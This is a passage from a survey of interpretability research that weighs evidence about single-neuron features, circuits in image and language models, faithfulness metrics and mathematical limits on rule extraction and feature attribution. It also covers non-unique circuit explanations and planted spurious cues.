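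Experiments like these are expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. Kenny and colleagues therefore tested whether 14 AI models could stand in for human participants. They gave the models versions of five earlier studies and checked whether the models ranked the explanations in the same order as people had. The rankings generally agreed. Agreement was less reliable for model repair, where 12 of the 14 models showed some agreement but only five did so clearly. Kenny and colleagues recommend using AI models alongside human participants, not instead of them.

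## Neurons and circuits: experiments that change the network

An image can show what activates a neuron most strongly, but not what the network uses the neuron for. To find that out, researchers delete the neuron or alter its activation, then check how the output changes. They test proposed circuits the same way.

### Matching units to concepts

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, first looked for a systematic way to say what each unit detects. They gathered photographs in which people had marked almost 1,200 concepts, such as lamps, legs, wood and the color red. For each unit (here a channel), they found the image regions where its activation was in its top 0.5%, and compared these regions with the marked ones:

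$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap L|}{|M \cup L|}$$

$M$ is the area where the unit is highly active and $L$ is the area people labeled with the concept, both added up over all the images. Suppose a unit is highly active over 1,000 pixels, lamps cover 3,000, and the two areas share 600. The score is 600 / 3,400, or about 0.18. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector if it scored above 0.04. This is a low threshold, since an overlap of 154 pixels would be enough in this example.

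People also rated whether the automatic labels fit. Among units that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, but only 37% in the first. They accepted 91% of the labels written by people in the last layer and 82% in the first.

Bau and colleagues tested whether concepts could be found as easily in any mixture of units as in single units. They replaced the 256 units of one layer with 256 random mixtures of them. This rotation loses no information, because the next layer can undo it. The mixtures detected 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original units, so training had evidently lined up many concepts with single units.

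### Deleting neurons

A unit that detects lamps might still be of little use to the network. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this by ablation, which means removing or neutralizing a component to see how the output changes. They first measured how strongly each unit preferred one class of image:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

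Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average for all the others. A unit that averages 5 for dogs and 1 for everything else scores 4/6, or 0.67. Morcos and colleagues then set one unit at a time to zero in three image classifiers.

Morcos and colleagues found that deleting selective units did no more damage than deleting others. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095. In a network trained on small photographs, it was −0.428, mainly because of the early layers, so deleting more selective units tended to do less damage. They warned that methods based on selective units, including feature visualization, "may be misleading".

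Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy was the wrong thing to measure. They deleted a unit that responded to beds in a network that sorted photographs into 365 kinds of places. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 15 percentage points for bedrooms and 23 for youth hostels. Deleting a waterfall unit lowered accuracy for waterfalls by 50 points. With 365 classes, a 50-point loss in one class lowers the average by only 0.14 points. They found that a unit's selectivity did predict how much deleting it would lower accuracy for the worst-affected class, and they regarded the two sets of results as compatible.

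Ablating single units can also mislead, because other units may do the same job and hide the loss. Leavitt and Morcos avoided this problem in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) by training networks with a penalty or a reward for selectivity. Networks could lose much of their selectivity with little or no loss of accuracy. A network can therefore do without units devoted to one class, even though such units are useful in networks that have them. It remains open whether the same is true of units for curves, fur or wheels, because Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that they had measured selectivity only for classes.

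### More features than neurons

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reported that many neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 (GoogLeNet) had no single meaning. One responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Such polysemantic neurons make weights hard to interpret. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

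Olah and colleagues suggested that networks do this to save space, and called the phenomenon superposition. A network can store more features than it has neurons if it gives each feature its own direction, or combination of activations, and if the features rarely occur together. For example, two neurons can store three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart:

- cat: (1, 0)
- car: (−0.5, 0.87)
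- flower: (−0.5, −0.87)

A later layer reads a feature back by multiplying each activation by the matching number in the feature's direction, adding the products, and setting any negative total to zero.

| What is in the image | Activations of the two neurons | Reading for cat | Reading for car | Reading for flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | −0.5, 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
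| Cat and car | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readings are perfect for one object, weaker for two and useless for three. The first neuron reacts to all three objects, so it looks meaningless on its own, and deleting it would damage three features.

Olah and colleagues found that one layer of InceptionV1 had a neuron that detected cars by their windows above and wheels below. In the next layer, the network spread the car feature over several neurons that mainly detected dogs, and no single neuron was dedicated to cars.

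Superposition is compatible with the claim that features are directions, but makes them much harder to find because there are infinitely many combinations to consider. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to look for these directions in the same network.

### Curve detectors

The most careful study of single neurons, *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata et al., 2020), examined ten neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1 that seemed to detect curves, each at a different angle. Cammarata and colleagues chose curves partly because they are easy to draw and the neurons are only a few layers from the input. They generated images to activate the neurons, rotated photographs until one neuron switched off and the next switched on, and drew artificial curves with different radii, angles and colors.

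Cammarata also sorted more than 800 image patches by hand without seeing how strongly they activated one of the neurons. The patches that activated it strongly were reliably curves. But strong activations were rare, and curves and imperfect curves accounted for only about 55% of the neuron's expected activation. Cammarata and colleagues attributed the rest to noise and to faint curves he had missed, some of which they could reveal with another attribution method. Barely perceptible changes to a drawn curve could also shift the neurons' activation by several standard deviations.

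In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) then tried to build the curve detectors themselves. The learned weights followed a readable pattern. A curve detector receives positive weights from detectors of short, similarly angled curves at each point along its arc, and negative weights from detectors of curves that bend the other way. The team set the weights of an artificial version by hand, and its responses to drawn curves were close to those of the learned neurons across a range of radii and angles. The artificial neurons handled color and texture less well. The circuit has roughly 50,000 weights and biases, but most of it consists of rotated copies of the same few patterns, so there was far less to understand than in a circuit of 50,000 unrelated parameters.

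The curve detectors would have been unlikely to work if the account of the weights were wrong. Their success is the best early evidence for the promise that researchers would understand circuits well enough to predict the effect of changing them (claim 14). It also strongly supports the claim that people can rigorously study at least some features. *Zoom In* has further examples, including neurons that nobody on the team had expected to find, which detect a boundary between fine and coarse patterns.

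The broader claim, that features like these are the basic units of neural networks, has weaker support. The rotation experiment in *Network Dissection* supports it by showing that not all directions are equally understandable. The many polysemantic neurons count against it, as does the later finding by Zimmermann and colleagues that people could predict extreme activations in image classifiers but did much worse with ordinary ones.

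### A circuit for choosing a name

Language models raise a different problem because much of their computation moves information between words. Components called attention heads do this. At each position in a text, a head gives weight to certain earlier positions and copies information from them. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how this model finishes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. The model gives every possible next word a score, or logit. The right name scored 3.56 higher than the other name on average, and it scored higher 99.3% of the time.

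To find the heads responsible, they used a form of activation patching, in which researchers copy an internal activation from one run of a model into another:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and record the gap between the two names.
2. Run it on the same sentence with three unrelated names, so that no name occurs twice, and save what every head produces.
3. Run the original sentence again, but replace one head's output with the saved one, and only on its direct route to the final scores.
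4. Measure how far the gap shrinks. A large drop means that the head was supplying information about which name to choose.
5. Treat the heads found in this way as the new destination, and search for earlier heads that influence them.

Working backward like this, Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 heads in seven groups that works in three main steps. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred before. Others send this information on, mostly as the position of the first "John" and less as the name itself, which steers the last group's attention away from "John". The last group then attends to the remaining name and copies it to the output. To check the copying separately, they fed names through these final heads. The name was among a head's top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

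They next tested whether the circuit could do the task alone. They ablated every attention head outside it by replacing the head's output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. This average retains the grammar of the sentence but not which name was repeated. They left the MLP layers (the layers of ordinary neurons between the attention layers) untouched. The score gap fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit preserved 87% of the gap, which is its faithfulness score. This does not mean that the circuit chose the right name 87% of the time.

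The other results were less reassuring. When Wang and colleagues deleted all the heads that copy the name, the gap shrank by only 5%, because other heads took over. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit. A complete circuit should react like the full model when both lose the same heads. The circuit did so for randomly chosen heads, but a deliberate search found sets of heads whose removal made the two gaps differ by as much as 3.09, almost the size of the original gap. Wang and colleagues mostly couldn't make sense of these sets. A simpler circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that lower the right name's score, was about as faithful and did about as badly in this search.

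Wang and colleagues did not know how the heads in the middle step find the repeated name. They also did not know what the MLP layers contribute, even though the model could not do the task at all without the MLP layers after the first.

Wang and colleagues used the circuit to make a correct prediction. If the model relies on detecting repeated names, an extra sentence that repeats the right name should make it err more often. With "Mary had a good day" inserted in the middle, the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence mentioned John instead, it did so 0.4% of the time. Wang and colleagues conceded that someone could have devised this test without the circuit, given enough effort.

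### How the ablation affects the score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed that a score such as 87% depends on how researchers run the test as well as on the circuit. The score is

$$\frac{F_{\text{correct}} - F_{\text{incorrect}}}{M_{\text{correct}} - M_{\text{incorrect}}} \times 100$$

where $M$ stands for the scores of the full model and $F$ for those of the model after ablation. It can exceed 100, since some of the removed heads may have been working against the right answer.

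Researchers have to decide, among other things, whether to remove whole heads or only the connections between them, at which word positions, and what to put in place of the missing activations. Zeros are the simplest replacement, but zero may be an unusual value for the model. An average over comparison sentences keeps whatever those sentences have in common. An activation from a single other sentence brings in that sentence's information, which may point to a wrong answer. Miller and colleagues compared seven well-known studies, including the one by Wang and colleagues, and no two had made all the same choices.

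Wang and colleagues described the name circuit as a set of connections, but tested it by removing whole heads. This leaves every connection between the remaining heads intact, including those that are not part of the description. When Miller and colleagues varied such details of the test, the scores for this and other published circuits changed a great deal. Replacing activations with those from another sentence gave lower scores than replacing them with averages. Which replacement does more damage can also depend on the model. Morcos and colleagues had found that averages did more damage than zeros in their image classifiers.

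Miller and colleagues concluded that the choice of ablation partly defines the task that the circuit has to perform. When the ablation replaces activations with averages over sentences of the same form, for example, those averages already contain the grammar, so the name circuit only has to choose between the names. A score of 87% is good evidence that these heads do most of that narrower task. Finding out whether the circuit explains how GPT-2 small completes the whole sentence would require a harder test.

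### Searching again

By 2026, computer programs did much of the searching for circuits, so researchers could repeat a search many times and compare the results. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) found that small changes to the search often mattered a lot, which they should not if a circuit is a fact about the network. One widely used program returned substantially different circuits when only the order in which it examined the heads within each layer changed. Another program's results depended on which names appeared in the sentences about Mary and John, although the names are irrelevant to the task.

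*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied several choices at once, such as the search method, the type of ablation and the size of the circuit, using only options from published work. On a scale where higher numbers mean less stable circuits, the results scored 0.27, compared with 0.42 for random circuits of the same size. The searches therefore found some real structure, but the analyst's choices also strongly affected the results. The experiment covered one model and one task.

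The circuit researchers find also depends on how the prompts are worded. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) distinguish between changes in a circuit that come from drawing a new sample of prompts and changes that come from rephrasing them. A better search method greatly reduced the effect of new samples. The effect of rephrasing was harder to reduce, because prompts with different templates tended to activate different circuits. The name circuit came from only 15 templates, and Wu and colleagues doubt that researchers can easily find one circuit that covers every way of phrasing a task.

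Some circuits are much more stable. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for the components that language models use to tell living things from objects. Three searches with different random seeds and examples found sets of components that overlapped by 80% to 100%. In four models, the largest with about 4 billion weights, ablating the 20 top-ranked components reduced faithfulness to between 0.01 and 0.06. The comparison ablations left it between 0.58 and 0.76.

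Results also tend to be more stable for large components than for small ones. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) searched five times for the circuit that a model of protein sequences uses to detect repeats. Of the 180 attention heads that appeared in any of the five circuits, 149 appeared in at least four. Only 3,394 of 9,461 neurons did, and the fraction of neurons was even smaller in a second model. An explanation in terms of heads may therefore be reproducible even if a more detailed one is not.

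A circuit may not have to be right in every detail to be useful for steering a model. *CircuitSteer* (2026) used circuits in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, to make the model less toxic and less likely to flatter its users. Circuits from two samples of examples shared 77% of their connections for toxicity and 58% for flattery, yet the corrections calculated from them were nearly identical and worked equally well. A successful correction is therefore weak evidence that the circuit is right in detail, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) warns that a circuit found in this way may not uniquely identify the mechanism.

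### Larger models

GPT-2 small has about 124 million weights and biases. Wang and colleagues took a first look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, and again found a few heads that directly affected the choice of name. But some of these heads did not attend to either name, which suggested a more complicated mechanism.

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum and colleagues studied how Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion weights, picks the letter of the right answer in multiple-choice questions. Activation patching still worked at this size and led them to a small set of heads and MLP layers that determined the letter. Explaining what the heads did was harder than finding them. Some seemed to represent an answer's place in the list, such as "the second option", but when the researchers replaced the usual A, B, C and D with random letters, this account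 explained only part of the heads' behavior.

In 2025 Anthropic's researchers introduced attribution graphs, each of which traces a circuit for one prompt. To build one, they train a more readable stand-in for the model's MLP layers, made of features similar to those of a sparse autoencoder. They then run the prompt, calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output, and discard the weak links. They test the resulting graph by changing features in the original model. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph led from Dallas to Texas to Austin. Replacing the Texas features with those for California changed the answer to Sacramento.

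That is the kind of successful prediction that *Zoom In* had called for, in a commercial language model. But in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and noted that their published examples were success cases. Even the successful graphs took the attention patterns as given, so they could not show why a head attended to one word and not another. Wang and colleagues had left a similar question open in GPT-2 small.

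The evidence therefore supports only part of the claim that researchers can rigorously understand circuits. They have identified components whose removal has the predicted effect in models from GPT-2 small to Claude 3.5 Haiku. But they have not accounted for everything that any of the language models does on even one simple task, and which parts they can explain depends on the prompt and the method.

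### Do different networks learn the same circuits?

Universality, the claim that similar features and circuits form in different networks (claim 15), began with the least evidence. Olah and colleagues had seen curve detectors and a few other simple features in several image classifiers, including AlexNet and InceptionV1, and in networks trained on places instead of objects. They called this evidence "anecdotal". Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) point out in *Unboxing the Black Box* that universality affects whether lessons from toy models carry over to the largest ones.

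Toy models allow a stricter test, because researchers can work out nearly everything such a network does. Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on modular addition, which works like a clock. Eight hours after seven o'clock it is three, because 7 + 8 = 15 and 15 − 12 = 3. The network learned to treat numbers as angles. On a clock, 7 is 210 degrees and 8 is 240. Together they make 450 degrees, or one full turn plus 90, which is three o'clock. It added the angles with a formula from trigonometry:

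$$\cos(\omega(a+b)) = \cos(\omega a)\cos(\omega b) - \sin(\omega a)\sin(\omega b)$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the two numbers, and $\omega$ sets how far around the circle each step goes. The network used several values of $\omega$ at once. Removing those values from its calculations ruined its answers, but removing other values did not.

Zhong and colleagues (2023) found a different method, which they named "Pizza", in some networks trained on this task, so universality does not hold strictly. Pizza uses the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle instead of adding their angles. The method a network learned depended on details of its design, and some networks ran several imperfect copies of a method side by side.

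Chughtai and colleagues (2023) studied a broader family of tasks, in which a network must combine operations such as reorderings of a list. As *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recounts, the networks consistently learned the same general algorithm, but the representations they used varied with the random seed. In modular addition, for instance, two networks might both turn numbers into angles but use different values of $\omega$. The results support a weak form of universality but contradict a strong one.

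Evidence from larger networks points to a similar conclusion, though it is less precise. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) expect such a theory partly because different models form common representations. But two networks can represent the same things and still compute with them differently, as the two methods for modular addition show. A single model also appears to reuse circuits for related tasks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites work on Gemma 2B in which the circuit for matching a verb to its subject was much the same in English and Spanish.

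Researchers who understand a circuit in one network therefore have a good idea of what to look for in the next. But they can't assume the circuit will be there, and because the details differ, they have to trace and test it again.

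## Mathematical limits on explanations

A proof can show that no method of a certain kind will always succeed, which goes further than an experiment showing that a method fails on particular networks. Researchers have proved such limits for extracted rules and for attribution scores. They have also counted the competing explanations of small networks to show that a circuit need not be unique. How much each result undermines a promise depends on the result's assumptions.

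### Finding and checking rules

The main results on rules depend on a puzzle called satisfiability. Given a list of conditions on true-or-false variables, such as "A or B or not C", the task is to decide whether any choice of values meets them all. With 64 variables there are about 18 quintillion choices. Nobody knows a method that solves every such puzzle in reasonable time as the number of variables grows, and most computer scientists believe there is none. A problem at least this hard is called NP-hard.

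*Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* shows how to turn any such puzzle into a network of ReLU units:

1. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, where 1 means true and 0 means false.
2. For each of the $q$ conditions, hidden units compute a number $c_i$, which is 1 if the inputs meet the condition and 0 if they don't.
3. The output is $\text{ReLU}\big(\sum_i c_i - (q - 1)\big)$.

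With three conditions, the output is 3 − 2 = 1 if the inputs meet all of them and 2 − 2 = 0 if they meet only two. Inputs such as 0.7 can produce values in between, but the output still reaches 1 only if the puzzle has a solution. The rule "the output is always below 1" is therefore true exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A program that could quickly check any rule on any network could also quickly solve any of these puzzles.

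A single input that breaks a rule refutes it, but confirming the rule may require showing that none of an enormous number of inputs breaks it. The hardest problems of this type are called co-NP-complete, and the paper proves that checking ordinary if-then rules and M-of-N rules is co-NP-complete. Deciding whether a set of rules is free of contradictions, or whether it determines the output for every input, is also co-NP-hard.

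The same network shows why short rule sets are hard to find. If the puzzle has no solution, the network's output never reaches 1, and a single rule is enough to describe its behavior. A program that always found the shortest rules would therefore reveal whether the puzzle has a solution. *On the complexity of rule extraction from neural networks and network-querying* (Golea, 1996) had shown decades earlier that extracting a minimal set of rules is NP-hard.

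Some kinds of rules take even more computation to extract. *Extraction of Fuzzy Logic Rules from Data* (Holena, 2005) considers fuzzy rules, whose conditions can be partly true. Existing methods needed networks built for the purpose. Holena showed that extracting such rules from ordinary networks is possible in principle, but the computation required grows doubly exponentially. For example, $2^{2^n}$ is 16 when $n$ is 2 and more than 4 billion when $n$ is 5.

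### Hard cases and typical cases

These results concern the worst case. If, as most researchers believe, no fast method can solve every satisfiability problem, then any method for checking rules will fail or be slow on some networks. A network trained to diagnose heart disease may not be one of them. Engineers routinely solve satisfiability problems with many thousands of variables, because practical problems tend to have structure that a program can exploit. D'Avila Garcez, Broda and Gabbay (2001), in *Symbolic knowledge extraction from trained neural networks*, reported very high fidelity on textbook examples and real applications.

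Proofs about particular rules are sometimes feasible too. By 1995, Thrun had developed validity interval analysis, which gives every unit a range of possible values and narrows the ranges layer by layer. If assuming that a rule fails leads to contradictory ranges, the rule must hold. The method can leave a true rule unproved. Its existence casts doubt on the remark in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* that nobody had previously tried to verify extracted rules.

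The promise that a small tree would agree with the network on nearly all new cases (claim 1) needs no such proof, because sampling is enough. Suppose the tree and the network agree on 3,000 randomly chosen cases. If they disagreed on one case in 1,000 overall, the chance of seeing no disagreement in the sample would be $0.999^{3000}$, or about 5%. A researcher can therefore be fairly confident that the true rate of disagreement is below one in 1,000, however large the network is. This holds only for cases of the same kind as the sample.

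These limits matter more for safety-critical work (claim 6), because an engineer may need to know that a network never gives a certain command, even on rare inputs that no sample contains. Knowing this requires proving that the rules hold for the network, which is intractable in the worst case.

The form of the extracted rules also affects how quickly a computer can answer questions about them. Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers*, examined nine questions people might ask about a classifier, such as whether a higher income could ever turn an approved loan into a refused one. For decision trees, a computer can answer all nine in a time that grows moderately with the size of the tree. For lists of if-then rules and neural networks with true-or-false inputs, it can answer none of them that quickly unless satisfiability turns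 out to be easy. This favors extracting trees, but the answers hold for the network only where the tree agrees with it. The result also covers only trees that test one feature at a time, which excludes the M-of-N tests that TREPAN uses.

*Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* also proves that if a finite set of rules gives the exact output of a ReLU network for every input, that output must be constant. Finitely many rules can specify only finitely many exact values, and the network's output changes continuously, so it can't jump from one value to another. The theorem is less damaging than it sounds, because most of the promises concerned classifiers, where the rules only have to name the right class.

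Researchers in the program knew about the basic difficulty while they were still making promises. Golea's report came out the same year as Craven's thesis, and Golea then worked with the 1995 survey's three authors on its successor, *The truth will come to light* (Tickle, Andrews and colleagues, 1998).

### What an attribution score leaves open

Suppose a bank's model gives an applicant's income a positive attribution score. It is tempting to conclude that a higher income would raise the chance of approval. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that for a large family of methods this conclusion can be no better than a guess. The family consists of the methods that satisfy two conditions:

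- *Completeness*: as in Integrated Gradients, the scores $\Phi_j$ add up to the difference in output between the input $x$ and the reference input $x'$.

$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - f(x')$$

- *Linearity*: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

For methods that use many reference inputs, the average output over them replaces $f(x')$. Integrated Gradients and SHAP satisfy both conditions. SHAP is a widely used method that averages how much the output changes when a feature is added to different combinations of the other features.

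A model with one input shows the problem. Let the reference input be 0, and let the input to explain be 1. The first model is $f(x) = x$. The second, $g$, rises three times as fast up to 0.5 and then falls:

$$g(x) = \begin{cases} 3x & \text{if } x \le 0.5 \\ 2 - x & \text{if } x > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

| Input | Output of $f$ | Output of $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (reference input) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
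| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 1 (input to explain) | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

Because there is only one feature, completeness fixes its score at 1 − 0 = 1 for both models. But near 1, raising the input raises the output of $f$ and lowers the output of $g$. Someone who sees only the score can't tell which model they have.

Conversely, the score can be negative even though raising the input raises the output. One example is a model that equals $x$ from 0.5 upward and $3 - 5x$ below that. Near 1 it behaves exactly like $f$, but its output at the reference input is 3, so its score is $1 - 3 = -2$.

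The general proof is similar. We choose two behaviors to distinguish near the input, such as rising and falling, and build a model for each that depends on only one feature. Linearity lets us consider that feature alone, and completeness then makes its score depend only on the model's output at the input and at the reference inputs. We can therefore change each model away from the input until the two scores match, while leaving its behavior near the input unchanged.

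Bilodeau and colleagues state the result in terms of a test that sees only the scores and must decide between the two behaviors. Its specificity is the lowest probability of a correct answer over all models with the first behavior. Its sensitivity is the same for the second behavior. The theorem is

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

A coin toss already reaches 1, since it is right half the time in both cases. The proof requires some reference inputs to lie outside the neighborhood in question, as an all-black image normally does. It also requires a class of models rich enough to contain the bent ones, a condition that neural networks of moderate size meet but linear models don't.

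None of this contradicts the guarantees that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proved for Integrated Gradients, but people use the scores to answer other questions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer drug trials that took near-zero scores to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the survival result. The theorem shows that a score of zero doesn't justify that conclusion without further assumptions. This weakens the case for using such scores to find faults in a model (claim 9), such as reliance on a watermark in an X-ray.

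### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem covers every possible model, but training might rarely produce the ones for which the scores are misleading. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at averages. In one family of simple curves with randomly chosen coefficients, the score had the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of the models.

They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard data sets, five tabular and three of images, and used the scores to predict how the output would respond when one feature changed. Predictions from Integrated Gradients and SHAP were about as accurate as guessing in almost every experiment. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image tests treated single pixels as features, so they are weak evidence about whether a heatmap picks out the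 right region.

The theorem doesn't apply to the plain gradient, because the gradient isn't complete. In the example above, the gradient is 1 for $f$ and −1 for $g$, so it distinguishes the two. For small enough changes, it always distinguishes a model that responds to a feature from one that barely does. It can still mislead about larger changes, since an output may rise briefly and then fall.

The most reliable remedy is to run the model again. At an input of 1.1, $f$ gives 1.1 and $g$ gives 0.9, and no attribution is necessary. Bilodeau and colleagues worked out how many runs it takes to discover whether a model responds to a feature. If its output can change by at most $L$ per unit of input, and we want to detect a change of at least $\varepsilon$ within a distance $\delta$, then $n$ random trials succeed with probability

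$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

For $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five trials find the response 92% of the time. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together. With ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, it takes roughly 20,000 runs to find the response more than 90% of the time. That is practical for most models, but the same approach would be infeasible for all the pixels of a photograph.

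The theorem appeared five years after Integrated Gradients and four years after the randomization tests of Adebayo and colleagues, which had already provided practical warnings. Been Kim worked on both the tests and the theorem. The theorem helps explain why methods with attractive guarantees could disappoint, but nobody had proved it when researchers made their promises.

### Several circuits for one behavior

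For circuits, the evidence comes from exhaustive counting instead of a general proof. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one explanation passes the usual tests for a circuit. One counterexample is enough to refute such a guarantee, and they found a great many.

The main example was a network that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. A network could check for "A or B, but not both", or for "A without B, or B without A". Both methods give the same answers through different intermediate steps. The network was small enough, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, for a computer to try every possible circuit.

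Méloux and colleagues first deleted the rest of the network around each circuit and checked whether the circuit still computed XOR. Eighty-five circuits did so perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logical steps, such as "and" or "or", that fitted the neurons' activations. They found an average of 536 interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

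Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for neurons that carry out its steps. To test a match, they changed an intermediate value in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network and compared the outputs. They tried two algorithms and found a total of 159 different ways to match them to neurons that passed the test perfectly. Intervening on a network is therefore not always enough to settle which explanation is right. One weakness of this test is that it changes only the neurons that an explanation mentions. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, under which researchers would also have to justify leaving the other neurons out.

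The counts probably exaggerate the disagreement. Two circuits count as different if one includes a single extra neuron, and two explanations count as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. But preferring the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation.

Larger networks had more explanations. The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Language models perform far more than four tasks, which is some reason to hope they are less ambiguous. But the last layers of a bigger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones still contained 3,209 valid circuits.

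Méloux and colleagues acknowledged that their toy networks differ drastically from language models. Three papers from 2026 took up the question in larger ones:

- *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found different circuits for the same task in Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion weights. The circuits were functionally interchangeable, which makes their differences fairly harmless.
- *Explanation Multiplicity* accepted that explanations need not be unique and measured the consequences for a company that has to file one with a regulator. Its circuits were not interchangeable.
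- *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of language models. Alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

The first two findings may be compatible. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* varied the inputs while keeping the task fixed. *Explanation Multiplicity* also varied the type of ablation, which partly defines the task, as Miller and colleagues had argued. There is no reason to expect circuits for slightly different tasks to be interchangeable.

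Whether this matters depends on the promise. Méloux and colleagues note that someone who only wants to predict or control a model can accept several explanations if each one works. The promise that researchers would be able to predict the effects of editing a circuit (claim 14) could therefore still be met. The promise of auditing for dangerous behavior (claim 16) is more vulnerable, because even if a harmless explanation passes every test, a harmful one might also pass.

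Researchers had practical signs of the problem before the exhaustive counts of 2025, which came five years after *Zoom In*. In 2022, Wang and colleagues found that a simpler version of their circuit for choosing names was about as faithful as the full one.

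## Practical tasks and simple baselines

When several explanations of a network pass the same tests, researchers can still ask which methods help people do something useful. The cleanest experiments use tasks with known answers. For example, a researcher plants a fault in a network and checks whether people using the method can find it. In an ordinary network nobody knows how many faults there are, so when a tool finds none, researchers can't tell whether it missed some or there were none to find.

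Success on a practical task means little without comparison to a baseline, a simpler method for the same task. Suppose auditors find 80% of planted faults with an elaborate tool. If other auditors find 85% just by searching the training data, the tool works but isn't needed for this job. Researchers also have to build the baseline as carefully as the method they are testing, because almost any method can beat a badly built baseline.

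### Planted cues

A spurious cue accompanies the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to it, such as a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) planted one by placing every bird in the training photographs against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network learned to rely on the backgrounds, and could sort pictures of only sky or bamboo with 97% accuracy.

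The heatmaps did highlight the background. For all 15 attribution methods, the maps were similar to those expected from a network that used only the background, with similarity scores from 0.78 to 0.98. These scores depend on how one defines the ideal map. The method that scored 0.98 scored below 0.1 when its maps were compared with a plain mask of the background.

Fifty-four people acted as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. They saw each network's predictions and heatmaps, then rated whether they would recommend it, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). For a sound network, the median rating was 4 with two of the three heatmap methods and 3 with the other. For a network that relied on the background of the picture, the median was 2 with two methods and 3 with one. Most participants noticed that the heatmaps highlighted the wrong part of the picture, yet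 some still recommended the network. They more firmly rejected a network trained on wrong labels, but mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong.

In that experiment the cue was visible in every picture. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked what happens when users do not know which cue to look for. They mention the best-known success of this kind, in which the inventors of LIME showed that a network recognized wolves by the snow behind them. Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to rely on a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. The tasks were estimating age from hand X-rays, assessing knee X-rays and naming dog breeds.

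When an X-ray included the tag and the network relied on it, the heatmaps usually highlighted the tag. But a heatmap can't highlight a tag that isn't in the picture, so someone who inspected only untagged X-rays would get no warning that the network relied on tags. The blur was hard to detect even for someone who knew about it.

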